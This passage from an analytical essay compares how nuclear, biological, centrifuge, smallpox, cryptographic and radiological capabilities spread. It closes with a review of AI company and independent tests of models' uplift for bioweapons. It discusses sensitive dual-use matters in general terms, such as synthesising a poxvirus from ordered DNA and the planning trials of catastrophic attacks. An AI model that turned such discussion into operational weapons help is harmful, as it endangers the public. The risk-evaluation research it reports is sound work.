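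| Soviet Union | About 60 years, an estimated $35 billion | Rigid planning, political interference, secrecy, rivalry between agencies | Large stocks of several agents, but little from its later genetic work |
| Iraq | 20 years, over $80 million in the last five | Choice of staff for loyalty, management by fear | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years, over $30 million | Secrecy, weak expertise, corruption | Poisons for assassination |
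| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years, about $10 million | Secrecy, weak expertise, a forced move | No working weapon |

The Soviet programme cost about fifty times as much as the American one, before any adjustment for prices. It had many more scientists and lasted more than twice as long. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book, describes how pressure to follow correct procedures led some Soviet staff to fake results. The programme's sites were far apart, and secrecy made it harder for staff at different sites to learn from each other. Moving production between sites caused long delays and repeated failures in both the Soviet and the American programmes.

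Iraq's biological programme was small, with about a hundred people. It started with a reasonably strong group of scientists, but the regime soon replaced many of them with party loyalists. Hymans blamed political control for the failure of Iraq's nuclear project, so his explanation and hers agree here. But Kampani, in his review of Hymans, lists the biological programme among Iraq's successes. He seems to be counting the weapons it produced, whereas she asks whether they would have worked.

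Nuclear programmes also lose skill when work stops. Her book describes how the American government tried to resume production of a foam used in Trident missile warheads in the early 2000s. Specialists had retired and priorities had changed since the Cold War, and the work was delayed and its costs rose. Tacit knowledge therefore matters in both fields. She told Hear This Idea that biology differs because living material behaves less predictably and each agent requires its own expertise, while a nuclear programme must also overcome a shortage of nuclear material.

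### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

According to Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, only two groups or individuals outside governments are known to have tried to make a biological weapon such as anthrax and spread it as an aerosol: the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, in the 1990s, and whoever sent the anthrax letters in 2001.

Aum's biological work drew much less attention than its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, spent several years investigating that work, and the Center for a New American Security published the results as *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the team interviewed senior members of the sect, some of them on death row. Those prisoners knew the programme first-hand, but they were recalling events more than a decade old and had reasons to play down their own part.

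The sect had money, laboratories and scientifically trained members, but it failed with biological agents and succeeded with a chemical one. Danzig attributes this largely to the kind of skill required. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he says a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the sect set back its work by moving it from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid discovery, because it lost tacit knowledge in the move.

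Aum is weaker evidence about material than about skill. Genetic tests later showed that the anthrax it released was a harmless vaccine strain, so it had not obtained a dangerous organism either. The case is also weak evidence of what a better-staffed group could do. In Project BACUS, people with ordinary industrial experience grew harmless bacteria within weeks, and such people are fairly common. Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not deter the sect, and the police arrested its leaders after the subway attack, so nobody knows what it would have achieved with more time.

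Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, had spent about twenty years working on anthrax vaccines at Fort Detrick. If the FBI was right, the one attack of this kind that worked relied on skills the attacker learned in a government laboratory.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, the case supports the view that skill is the barrier, but it counts against the idea that a weapon always takes a team. He would have needed no help with the crime, although he had learned his trade among colleagues in an established laboratory. He would also have avoided the problem of large-scale production, because the attack involved only a handful of letters. If the FBI was wrong, the case is harder to interpret, because the sender may have been another insider or someone with much less experience than the theory requires.

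### Open knowledge that few could use

Biological knowledge was open for almost anyone to read, but in these histories very few of those who tried to turn it into a weapon succeeded. Calling it simply uncontrolled is therefore misleading. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that only the United States and the Soviet Union had developed biological weapons, and that even their success was limited. Ten states have built nuclear weapons. Her standard is stricter than most, and the two counts are not directly comparable, but they do not support the common belief that biological weapons are easier to make. Hymans, reviewing her book, concluded that modern biological weapons are at least as hard to produce as nuclear ones.

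The skill barrier makes weapons harder to build, but governments do not control it the way they control fissile material, which they guard and can choose to guard better. Nobody put the barrier in place deliberately or can be sure of keeping it there. A government can retain its own experts, but it cannot stop universities and drug companies from training people in most of the underlying techniques.

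Law did contribute indirectly, because after 1972 members of the Biological Weapons Convention that wanted such weapons had to work in secret. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy hurts a programme by restricting what its staff can learn from one another. Compartmentalization caused similar problems for the Manhattan Project, but that project had far more money and much of the country's best talent. Even without inspectors, the treaty may therefore have slowed the Soviet and Iraqi programmes by giving them a reason to hide their work.

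Nuclear and biological weapons both require skill that is hard to acquire. This helps explain why both are rare, but it cannot by itself explain why only nuclear knowledge proved controllable. Unlike biological weapons, nuclear weapons also have a chokepoint in fissile material.

### What counts as success

Hymans, who largely agrees with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, raises the most serious objection to her argument. In the roundtable of Eden and colleagues, he complains that she never says what would count as a successful weapon. An army wants one that works predictably, stores well and spares its own troops, but someone who only wants to kill many people needs much less.

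Hymans illustrates this with an accident. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. He writes that it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town. By her account, the Soviet Union did not begin large-scale tests of its anthrax weapon until the late 1980s. So a programme that was still failing by military standards had already come close to causing a catastrophe. Her evidence is therefore stronger on whether a state can build a reliable arsenal than on whether someone could cause mass deaths. Even so, the Soviet Union had reached that point only after decades of industrial-scale work, which no terrorist group has come near.

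Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if it was as badly organised as she says. She answers that the country's long tradition of research in the relevant sciences gave it a head start. He suggests that the programme's size and disorder may have helped, because its scientists could avoid interference from Moscow more easily than Iraqi scientists could avoid Saddam's. The available cases fit both explanations.

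She does not claim that a large programme could never succeed. In a favourable review, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) reads her as arguing that success is more likely in some settings than in others. On that reading, a rich state with good laboratories, patient leaders and competent managers could probably build an effective weapon, though few such states have wanted one since 1972.

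### Missing cases and newer methods

Researchers know most about weapons programmes that ended in defeat, defection, a trial or a change of government. They know much less about those that governments closed quietly or still hide, and Russia has never opened its military biological laboratories to outside scholars. The record may also omit groups that made a weapon but never used it, and it probably omits small groups that gave up early. These two omissions bias the evidence in opposite directions, so it is unclear whether the known cases make building a weapon look too hard or too easy.

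There are also very few cases. One success in two known attempts by non-state actors is statistically compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Hymans has more cases, but he told his reviewers that researchers need still more, along with better ways to measure the quality of a state's institutions. Alexander Montgomery has since tested one of Hymans's claims, that foreign help does little for badly run projects, on a larger set of nuclear programmes and found support for it.

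Interviews also have weaknesses. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea about a former Soviet scientist who at first said that terrorists could easily make an anthrax weapon. She asked him to go through the work stage by stage, and at each stage he thought of something else they would have to know. By the end he had changed his mind. American veterans also changed their minds. She thinks this shows that even experts underrate their tacit knowledge. That is plausible, but having to list every difficulty in turn may also lead people to overrate them. Her best reply is that the programmes did take decades and produce little, which is consistent with the interviews.

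Newer laboratory methods are a harder problem for Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, pointed out that in 2012, just as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was finishing her book, scientists announced a much easier way to edit genes. Montgomery added that the Soviet failure with engineered organisms is weak evidence about what genetic engineering can do, because that programme did so many other things badly.

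Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that new instruments rarely automate a whole task, and that users still need experience to notice when something has gone wrong. She cites one of the H5N1 influenza studies that caused alarm in 2011. The team had spent ten years preparing and four more on the research, and an eight-page article could not pass on what its members had learned.

This is good evidence against the idea that a novice could repeat the work by reading about it. It is weaker against the worry that the skill required is falling while the number of trained people grows. Some tacit knowledge also gets written down. In *Learning to build the bomb* (Physics Today, 2007), Alisa Carrigan argued that new nuclear states depend on tacit knowledge, and she mentioned a practical trick for assembling centrifuges. In *Constraining potential bomb builders*, Shariati (2008) replied that she had made the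 trick explicit by printing it, and that a country with a sound scientific education can work out for itself what others refuse to teach.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts part of this. She distinguishes skills that people could put into words if a colleague noticed them from skills that nobody can express. Better instruments, videos and perhaps AI models can reduce the need for the first kind much more easily than the second. The old programmes cannot show how much of the work depends on each kind, because their veterans learned both together over many years in the laboratory.

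## Comparisons that separate secrecy, materials and community size

The gas centrifuge, the smallpox virus and cryptography each had only some of the three features (secrecy, scarce material and a small community), and the radioactive sources used in hospitals and industry have none, although they are nuclear materials. Smallpox virus was scarce and stayed with very few holders even though the science was open. Secrecy and vetting delayed the spread of cryptography and the centrifuge but did not stop it. These cases favour scarce material as the explanation for control. But the centrifuge also complicates that explanation, because many states learned to make fissile material and still did not build a bomb.

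### The gas centrifuge

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed so that the lighter uranium-235 partly separates from the heavier uranium-238. A plant with thousands of these machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. The Manhattan Project dropped the method because its trial machines kept breaking down. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, uses declassified American documents to trace the method's later development. In the Soviet Union, captured scientists including Gernot Zippe began to solve the technical problems, and Zippe later brought the results to an unclassified project at the University of Virginia. West German researchers published much of their own work. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three small machines from a German firm. The occupation authorities blocked the sale at American insistence, but Brazil got the machines a few years later.

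By 1960 the US government wanted gas centrifuge technology kept secret. Its contractor Union Carbide had estimated that producing bomb material with centrifuges would take about five years for an industrial country such as Sweden, six and a half for Israel or Brazil, and eight for Egypt or Cuba, which would also need an industrial country's help. In 1960 and 1961 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed with the United States to classify new work. British experts warned that the published research might already be enough to build an inefficient plant. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, Atomic Energy Commission staff knew that classification could restrict only the latest advances, so they also wanted controls on centrifuge exports and the uranium trade.

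Burr cites a Commission task force which found that, by late 1966, only 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method, and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons information. The centrifuge had the smallest group of cleared Americans of the three, but that did not stop its designs from spreading. In the mid-1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he worked for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The American count doesn't show how carefully the Dutch vetted people, but once four governments shared the technology, poor security in any one of them could expose it.

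In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former State Department adviser, argues that controls on supply could not have held the centrifuge back for long. He studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with once-secret American and British government studies. In his view, the basic machine of the 1960s has not become any harder to make, while ordinary engineering has improved everywhere, so at some point most countries could make it without foreign help or any material that exporters could withhold. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. A small plant is also very hard to detect.

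The record gives Kemp considerable support. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment plants did so without outside help, and Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) puts the number at 14. Kemp does not want to abolish export controls. He accepts that they make it harder to obtain better centrifuges or pursue other routes to the bomb, and that they add to the difficulties of a badly organised programme such as Libya's.

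Other researchers interpret the same history differently. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own, so they relied on illicit purchases abroad. Carnegie (2010), introducing a discussion with two people who had written books on nuclear suppliers, also said that those who seek nuclear weapons rarely build their programmes alone. If so, supply controls targeted the right states, even if many others did not need to import anything.

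Imports did not necessarily help, though. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that Khan's network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The stolen plans were incomplete and inaccurate, described a complicated machine that Urenco had already abandoned, and did not explain why its designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan gave up its own simpler design to pursue it. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the Pakistani machine took six years to develop, while countries that worked independently on simple ones took an average of two. The network's customers also bought the same parts, which helped American and British intelligence follow shipments and, in 2003, stop one bound for Libya. North Korea did better with the technology, but its first test, in 2006, used plutonium.

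The two-year average probably makes the simple centrifuge look easier to develop than it is. It comes from countries that were confident enough to work alone, such as Italy and Sweden, and the states that went to Khan may have done so because they lacked that confidence. Kemp argues convincingly that refusing to sell parts to an industrial country can no longer stop it, but his claim that this is true of nearly all states is less certain.

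Companies can also supply centrifuges without revealing how they work. James Acton, in the volume edited by Harris, describes how Urenco supplied plants in France and the United States as a "black box", so the operators never learned the classified details. But he also gives an example of how little governments may scrutinize a private technology. In 2012 American regulators licensed a plant that would enrich uranium with lasers, although no part of the government had assessed whether this would help others get the bomb. The company had made its own assessment, which reportedly had seven pages, including three of biographies of the people who wrote it.

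### Smallpox and horsepox

Smallpox offers a nearly controlled comparison. The biologists who study it belong to the same open field as those who study other viruses, and they published its genome in the 1990s, but access to the virus itself is more restricted. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and laboratories then destroyed or gave up their samples. Since the mid-1980s, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have had permission to keep the virus.

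As far as is publicly known, nobody else has obtained a usable stock, and no one has used smallpox as a weapon since eradication. But in 2014 staff found forgotten vials of the virus in a storeroom at the US National Institutes of Health, and the Soviet Union, an authorised holder, secretly developed smallpox as a weapon. Scarcity therefore restrained outsiders but not a state that already had the virus, much as the scarcity of plutonium does not restrain the nuclear-armed states. Still, limiting access to the virus seems to have worked for more than thirty years within an open science, which neither secrecy nor vetting of the whole field can explain.

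In 2017 news emerged that a Canadian team had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not known to harm people, from DNA it had ordered by mail. The team published the work in *Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments* (Noyce, Lederman and Evans, 2018). The DNA cost about $100,000, according to Michigan Public (2018). The University of Alberta's *Creation of synthetic horsepox virus could lead to more effective smallpox vaccine* (2018) says the drug company Tonix paid for the work and the researchers also hoped to use the technique for cancer treatments. NTI's *Risky Business* concluded that someone might recreate smallpox in the same way.

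Seth Lederman of Tonix told reporters that a main reason for the synthesis was that no natural sample of horsepox seemed to be available for vaccine research. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had one, which David Evans, who led the laboratory, had tracked down in 2014. Lederman did not know about the sample and said he would not have wanted the synthesis if he had. The apparent scarcity of the material had thus given people a reason to find a way around it.

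Evans's laboratory had long experience with this family of viruses, so the work does not show what a beginner could do, but it does change what protects the world from smallpox. An outsider once had to steal a sample from one of two guarded laboratories or find a forgotten sample. Now an expert team could in principle start from the published sequence. The remaining barriers are skill, the screening of DNA orders, and a World Health Organization rule that no laboratory other than those two may hold more than a fifth of the smallpox genome. The horsepox result does not apply to nuclear weapons, because plutonium cannot be made from a published description alone.

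### Cryptography

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, began as secret state work by a vetted community, but it has never needed a scarce material. During the Second World War and for decades afterward, government agencies did most of the advanced work. In 1954 the United States put encryption under the same export rules as tanks and missiles.

This system worked fairly well until researchers elsewhere took up the subject. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, found a way for two people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The agency kept it secret until 1997. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the same basic idea, now called public-key cryptography, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon added a practical method. The university researchers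 found the problem interesting and had the mathematics to solve it without a spy or a leak.

The US government then tried several of the measures it had used for nuclear information. In 1978 it put secrecy orders on two patent applications, but withdrew them after protests. In the early 1980s some academics agreed to let the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codemaking and codebreaking agency, see their papers before publication. Banks needed encryption for money transfers, and the government itself had published an encryption standard for this purpose in 1977. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free, strong encryption program, which soon spread abroad. The Clinton administration proposed a chip that would encrypt calls but let the police decode them with a court order, and dropped it after wide opposition. Software companies complained that they could export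 only weakened products. Some judges began to treat computer code as protected speech, and in 2000 the government lifted most of the export limits.

But secrecy had worked for a while. By 1974 the NSA and IBM both knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack certain codes, and IBM agreed to keep it secret. Academics did not publish the method until about 1990. A secret known to a few specialists can therefore last about fifteen years when few other people are looking for it, even if anyone with a computer could use it.

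The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because cryptographers needed no scarce material, and millions of businesses and private citizens wanted what they made. Either difference might have been enough to defeat the controls. Officials also had a much weaker case for suppressing encryption, since most of it protects people rather than harming them.

### Radioactive sources

Hospitals use radioactive caesium and cobalt to treat patients and sterilise equipment, and industry uses them to inspect welds. These materials cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but someone could scatter them with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". The idea is public and the materials are in use in nearly every country. Governments license the users, but there are far too many users to form a small vetted community.

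Control over the material is correspondingly loose. In 1987 scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a caesium source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open, and four people died. In 1995 Chechen separatists left a container of caesium in a Moscow park and told a television crew where to find it. Yet nobody has set off a dirty bomb. A British inquiry found that a state was probably behind the best-known murder with radioactive material, the killing of the Russian exile Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006.

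Harris thinks that a group without state backing may be able to acquire a dirty bomb, but that a usable nuclear weapon requires a dedicated national programme. This fits the material explanation. The nuclear industry's habits of secrecy and security did not keep caesium scarce once hospitals had a use for it. The absence of dirty-bomb attacks is harder to explain by secrecy, materials or community size. Dirty bombs would probably kill few people, and those who want to kill many have easier methods.

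### Features and outcomes

The table sets these four cases beside the two original ones.

| Technology | Secret early on | Scarce material | Small vetted community | Information kept | Capability stayed with few | No use by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Vetted, but not small | Partly | Yes, ten states | Yes |
| Most pathogens | No | No | No | No | No, for the early steps | No, but attacks are rare |
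| Gas centrifuge | From 1960 | No | Yes | No | No, about 20 states | Not itself a weapon |
| Smallpox virus since the 1980s | No | Yes, though synthesis now threatens this | Only for access to the stocks | No | Yes, two official holders | Yes |
| Cryptography | Yes, until the 1970s | No | Yes, until the 1970s | No, after some delay | No | Does not apply |
| Radioactive sources | No | No | No | No | No | No dirty bomb so far |

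The capability stayed with few holders only where the material was scarce. Smallpox supports this explanation most clearly and weakens the other two, secrecy and vetting, because biologists had the information and the field was open. Cryptography and the centrifuge had both protections but spread anyway, which weakens the case for either as a lasting barrier, although the delay in cryptography suggests that secrecy has some value. The spread of radioactive sources fits the material explanation, but none of the three explains their record of use, so non-use is poor evidence that anyone controlled the weapon.

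The centrifuge also shows that material scarcity only partly explains nuclear restraint. Natural uranium is fairly common. The ability to enrich it was scarce, but about twenty states acquired it. If scarcity were the only reason for restraint, many of those states should now have the bomb.

### Few states wanted the bomb

The main rival explanation is that nuclear weapons spread slowly because few governments wanted them enough. Allies protected states that lacked the bomb, the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it disreputable, and a state that tried to build one risked sanctions or attack. These deterrents could have worked even if the technology had been easy to get.

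The best evidence is the behaviour of states that could have gone further towards a weapon. Kemp notes that most countries that developed centrifuges stopped short of a weapon and seemed content to have the option. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, finds the same tendency over five decades among the few states that acquired the technology to make fissile material. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany as countries that explored building a weapon but lacked a strong enough reason to continue. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote a Brazilian navy minister of the early 1980s: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." His navy was secretly developing centrifuges at the time, so Brazil was interested in the technology.

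States have also changed their minds about nuclear weapons when their circumstances changed. Shariati points to South Africa, which built weapons while in conflict with its neighbours and destroyed them once the conflict eased. Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, used data on countries from 1945 to 2012 and concluded that reducing a state's demand for the bomb works better than reducing its capability. She also found that the most common forms of coercion are more likely to encourage a weapons programme than to end one. This counts against the idea that threats explain restraint, though such data would show little evidence of threats that deterred a government from ever starting a programme.

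Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, credits the treaty. By his count, only nine members are known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, and nearly all stopped well short of a weapon. He seems to leave out North Korea, which joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Statistical studies are less favourable to the treaty. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites a summary of 13 studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The treaty's effect is hard to measure partly because governments with no interest in the bomb are the most willing to sign, so membership would correlate with restraint even if the treaty had no effect.

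Statistical studies of demand for nuclear weapons more generally have similar weaknesses, so the individual histories are more persuasive. Solingen, in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, endorses Mark Bell's finding that most quantitative studies neither strongly explain the pattern of proliferation nor predict cases outside their own data. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, adds that most of this work assumes the causes were the same in 2010 as in 1945, although the technology became easier to get and the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates only from 1968.

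### How demand and difficulty affect each other

Whether a government wants the bomb depends partly on how long it would take to build and what would happen in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that foreign intelligence has a 10% chance each year of discovering a secret programme. A two-year programme would then have an 81% chance of staying hidden, and a six-year one a 53% chance. The longer programme also costs more and gives allies and enemies more time to act. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, before either country had a weapon. Some of what looks like low demand may therefore be a reasonable response to technical difficulty. If the work became much quicker, more governments might want the bomb.

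A government's motivation also affects its technical progress. A government with little interest spends little, appoints mediocre managers and makes slow progress, which then looks like a technical failure. Montgomery suggests that Libya may have wanted its programme largely as something to bargain with. A determined government can accept hardship and isolation for decades, as North Korea did. Counting the states that failed therefore does not show whether they lacked ability or will.

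Among centrifuge programmes, the states most able to build the machines were mostly not the ones with the strongest motives. Italy and Sweden could build them but had good reasons to stop. Pakistan, Iran and Libya had stronger motives or weaker ties to the West, but had much more trouble with the engineering. This mismatch may explain why centrifuges spread so slowly, even though neither technical difficulty nor lack of motive was a very high barrier by itself. But the mismatch is partly luck and could change. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) observes that several countries developing nuclear power, including Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, are in unstable regions and might come to want weapons. An industrial country that lost faith in its allies would already be able to build centrifuges.

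Low demand explains why so few states have the bomb better than it explains why nuclear knowledge proved controllable and biological knowledge did not. Most governments have renounced biological weapons too, and Kemp holds up the disgrace attached to chemical and biological weapons as a model for nuclear policy. If few states want either weapon, low demand cannot account for the difference. It also does little to explain why terrorists lack the bomb, since they have no alliances to lose and are hard to punish with sanctions. Their inability to make or obtain fissile material remains the stronger explanation.

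### What six cases can separate

Each of the three features can be present or absent, which gives eight possible combinations, but the six cases fill only four. Secrecy and vetting were both present in nuclear weapons, cryptography and the centrifuge, and both were largely absent in the other three. The comparison can separate scarce material from the other two features, but it cannot separate secrecy from vetting. That would require a field in which anyone could work but nobody could publish, or one in which vetted experts published freely. Neither is common, probably because governments that want to keep knowledge secret also want to choose who has it.

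Some of the table entries are also debatable. A reader who counts the special metals in a fast centrifuge as scarce material, or who dates the secrecy of cryptography differently, could reach a weaker result. The cases also differ in commercial value and in how much harm they can do, and either difference could have affected how hard governments tried to control them. The cases are not a random sample, because they are well known partly for the instructive ways in which control succeeded or failed.

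The evidence that scarce material is a lasting barrier comes mainly from two cases, nuclear weapons and smallpox. One more chokepoint that failed quickly, or one more open technology that stayed with a few holders, would change this assessment considerably.

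## What tests of AI models show in biology and in nuclear weapons

AI companies have published long accounts of how much their models could help with biological weapons, and almost nothing comparable about nuclear ones. They try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other resources available to them. If missing knowledge was the main obstacle, uplift should be large.

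### Two thresholds for biology

The fullest public results are in the system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) that Anthropic published in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version and has strong protections against misuse, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is for vetted users. Anthropic compares its models with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

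- **Known weapons (CB-1):** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it.
- **New weapons (CB-2):** the model can replace the scarce experts who are now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. A well-funded team could then do the whole job without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

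Anthropic calls scarce expertise the main barrier, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concluded the same from the Soviet and American programmes. They disagree about how much of that expertise a model can supply.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as past the threshold for known weapons, as it did several earlier models, although it finds this hard to say with full confidence. OpenAI calls its similar level High. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, was the first OpenAI product at that level for biology, meaning it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The company's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are at the same level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate set of biological tests for a higher level, Critical.

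### Generalists against specialists

Anthropic's most striking result came from an exercise in protecting rice from an imaginary engineered strain of rice blast, a fungal disease. Six biologists with doctorates each had 16 hours to plan a defence with a partner who was expert at using AI models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on rice blast or the fungus that causes it. The other three were general microbiologists.

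Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average. Since 16 hours is two working days, that implies the teams worked roughly 20 to 48 times as fast with AI.

Anthropic infers that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but the exercise had only six teams. If they had finished in random order, generalists would have taken the top two places 20% of the time. No team worked without the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The number of days saved is the graders' guess. The teams also produced only plans, which may still fail in a greenhouse even if an expert finds them convincing.

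In another trial, closer to the real threat, five teams each planned a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a heavy user of AI models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, and the least in acquiring and producing an agent. All five chose the same general class of agent, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The trial had no control group. Anthropic's chemical weapons trial did have one, and people with the model did significantly better than people with only the internet, but the groups had just seven and three people.

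Anthropic also gave the model tests that it could take on its own:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology questions, some with images | 56% | 22% for human experts |
| Two long planning tasks on acquiring a pathogen | 77% and 91% | 80%, the score Anthropic considers notable |
| Predicting how well unfamiliar RNA sequences work | Above the 90th percentile | 57 people from the top of the US job market in the field |
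| Designing better RNA sequences | Above the 75th percentile, with one of eight attempts beating the best person | The same 57 people |
| Predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Better than a specialised protein model | No human comparison |

The RNA and virus-shell tests used unpublished data, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. The results are good evidence that it can do skilled computational biology rather than repeat the literature. But the people who did the RNA task had two to three hours for it, which is a small part of a research project.

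### Why Anthropic stopped short of the higher threshold

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The first main reason for its conclusion was that the model was good at recombining published work but seldom produced an idea that reviewers found new, and tended to choose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work. The second was the model's poor strategic judgement. It carried out plans in which it had identified a flaw, and it underestimated how small failures add up over a long project.

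Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether any of the biological designs would work. Models often do worse on real-world tasks than in controlled tests, and getting their best scientific work still takes someone who knows both the science and the model. Reviewers found that the model's protocols stayed superficial until an expert improved them.

These are good reasons to think that Mythos 5 could not run a weapons programme for amateurs. They are less convincing as evidence that it falls below Anthropic's threshold, which concerns a well-funded team. Such a team could hire competent biologists to discard the model's bad ideas and catch its errors, and might then lack only the rare specialist. Anthropic accepts much of this. It thinks the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new weapons and materially improve their chances, and may already be able to replace world-class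 experts in a few areas. Anthropic therefore restricted the public version's help with advanced biology, even though it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

Anthropic reached the same verdict for two newer models, Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, with some uncertainty, and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records a change to the threshold for new weapons after the first verdict, so the company did not judge all three models against the same wording.

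Anthropic ran a larger exercise for Mythos 5.2 with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths (results quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with another recent Anthropic model. A team of experts on these viruses submitted the highest-rated report, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model still overrated how new its ideas were.

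Fifteen days is about a fifth of the 72.5 that graders estimated for the rice exercise with the older, weaker model. Because the tasks were different, the lower figure does not mean that uplift fell, and "working days saved" is not much use for comparing models across exercises. Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards closely, agrees that the threshold was probably not crossed but complains that Anthropic never says what result would have crossed it. He also doubts that this way of testing would catch a sudden change in advance.

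SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, using methods it chose itself. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61% on the same virology test, against 21.6% for experts. That was about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's score. The new model also improved slightly on questions about human pathogens, but did worse on molecular biology and on highly specialised questions. SecureBio saw no clear jump in biological ability. The best models already score so far above experts on such questions that a few more points are probably weak evidence of what anyone could do with the models' help.

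### Novices in the laboratory

The obvious weakness of all these tests is that none involved laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Active Site, a research organisation, reports on the largest trial that did. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants tried a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

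Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

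The trial shows that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in a few weeks. But with only four or five successes in each group, it could easily have missed a doubling of a small success rate, and a doubling would matter if many people were trying.

Novices gained much more when the work was done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biological problems. Those with a model were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two trials used different people and tasks, so the gap between 4 and 1.4 does not measure tacit knowledge. Still, a large gain on a computer and a small, uncertain one at the bench is what one would expect if practical skill is important.

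Until someone repeats the laboratory trial with current models, it is also weak evidence about what a beginner could do now. Its participants used models from more than a year before Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and those models were worse than the newer ones at diagnosing the problems that participants described when they got stuck.

### Can a model supply tacit knowledge?

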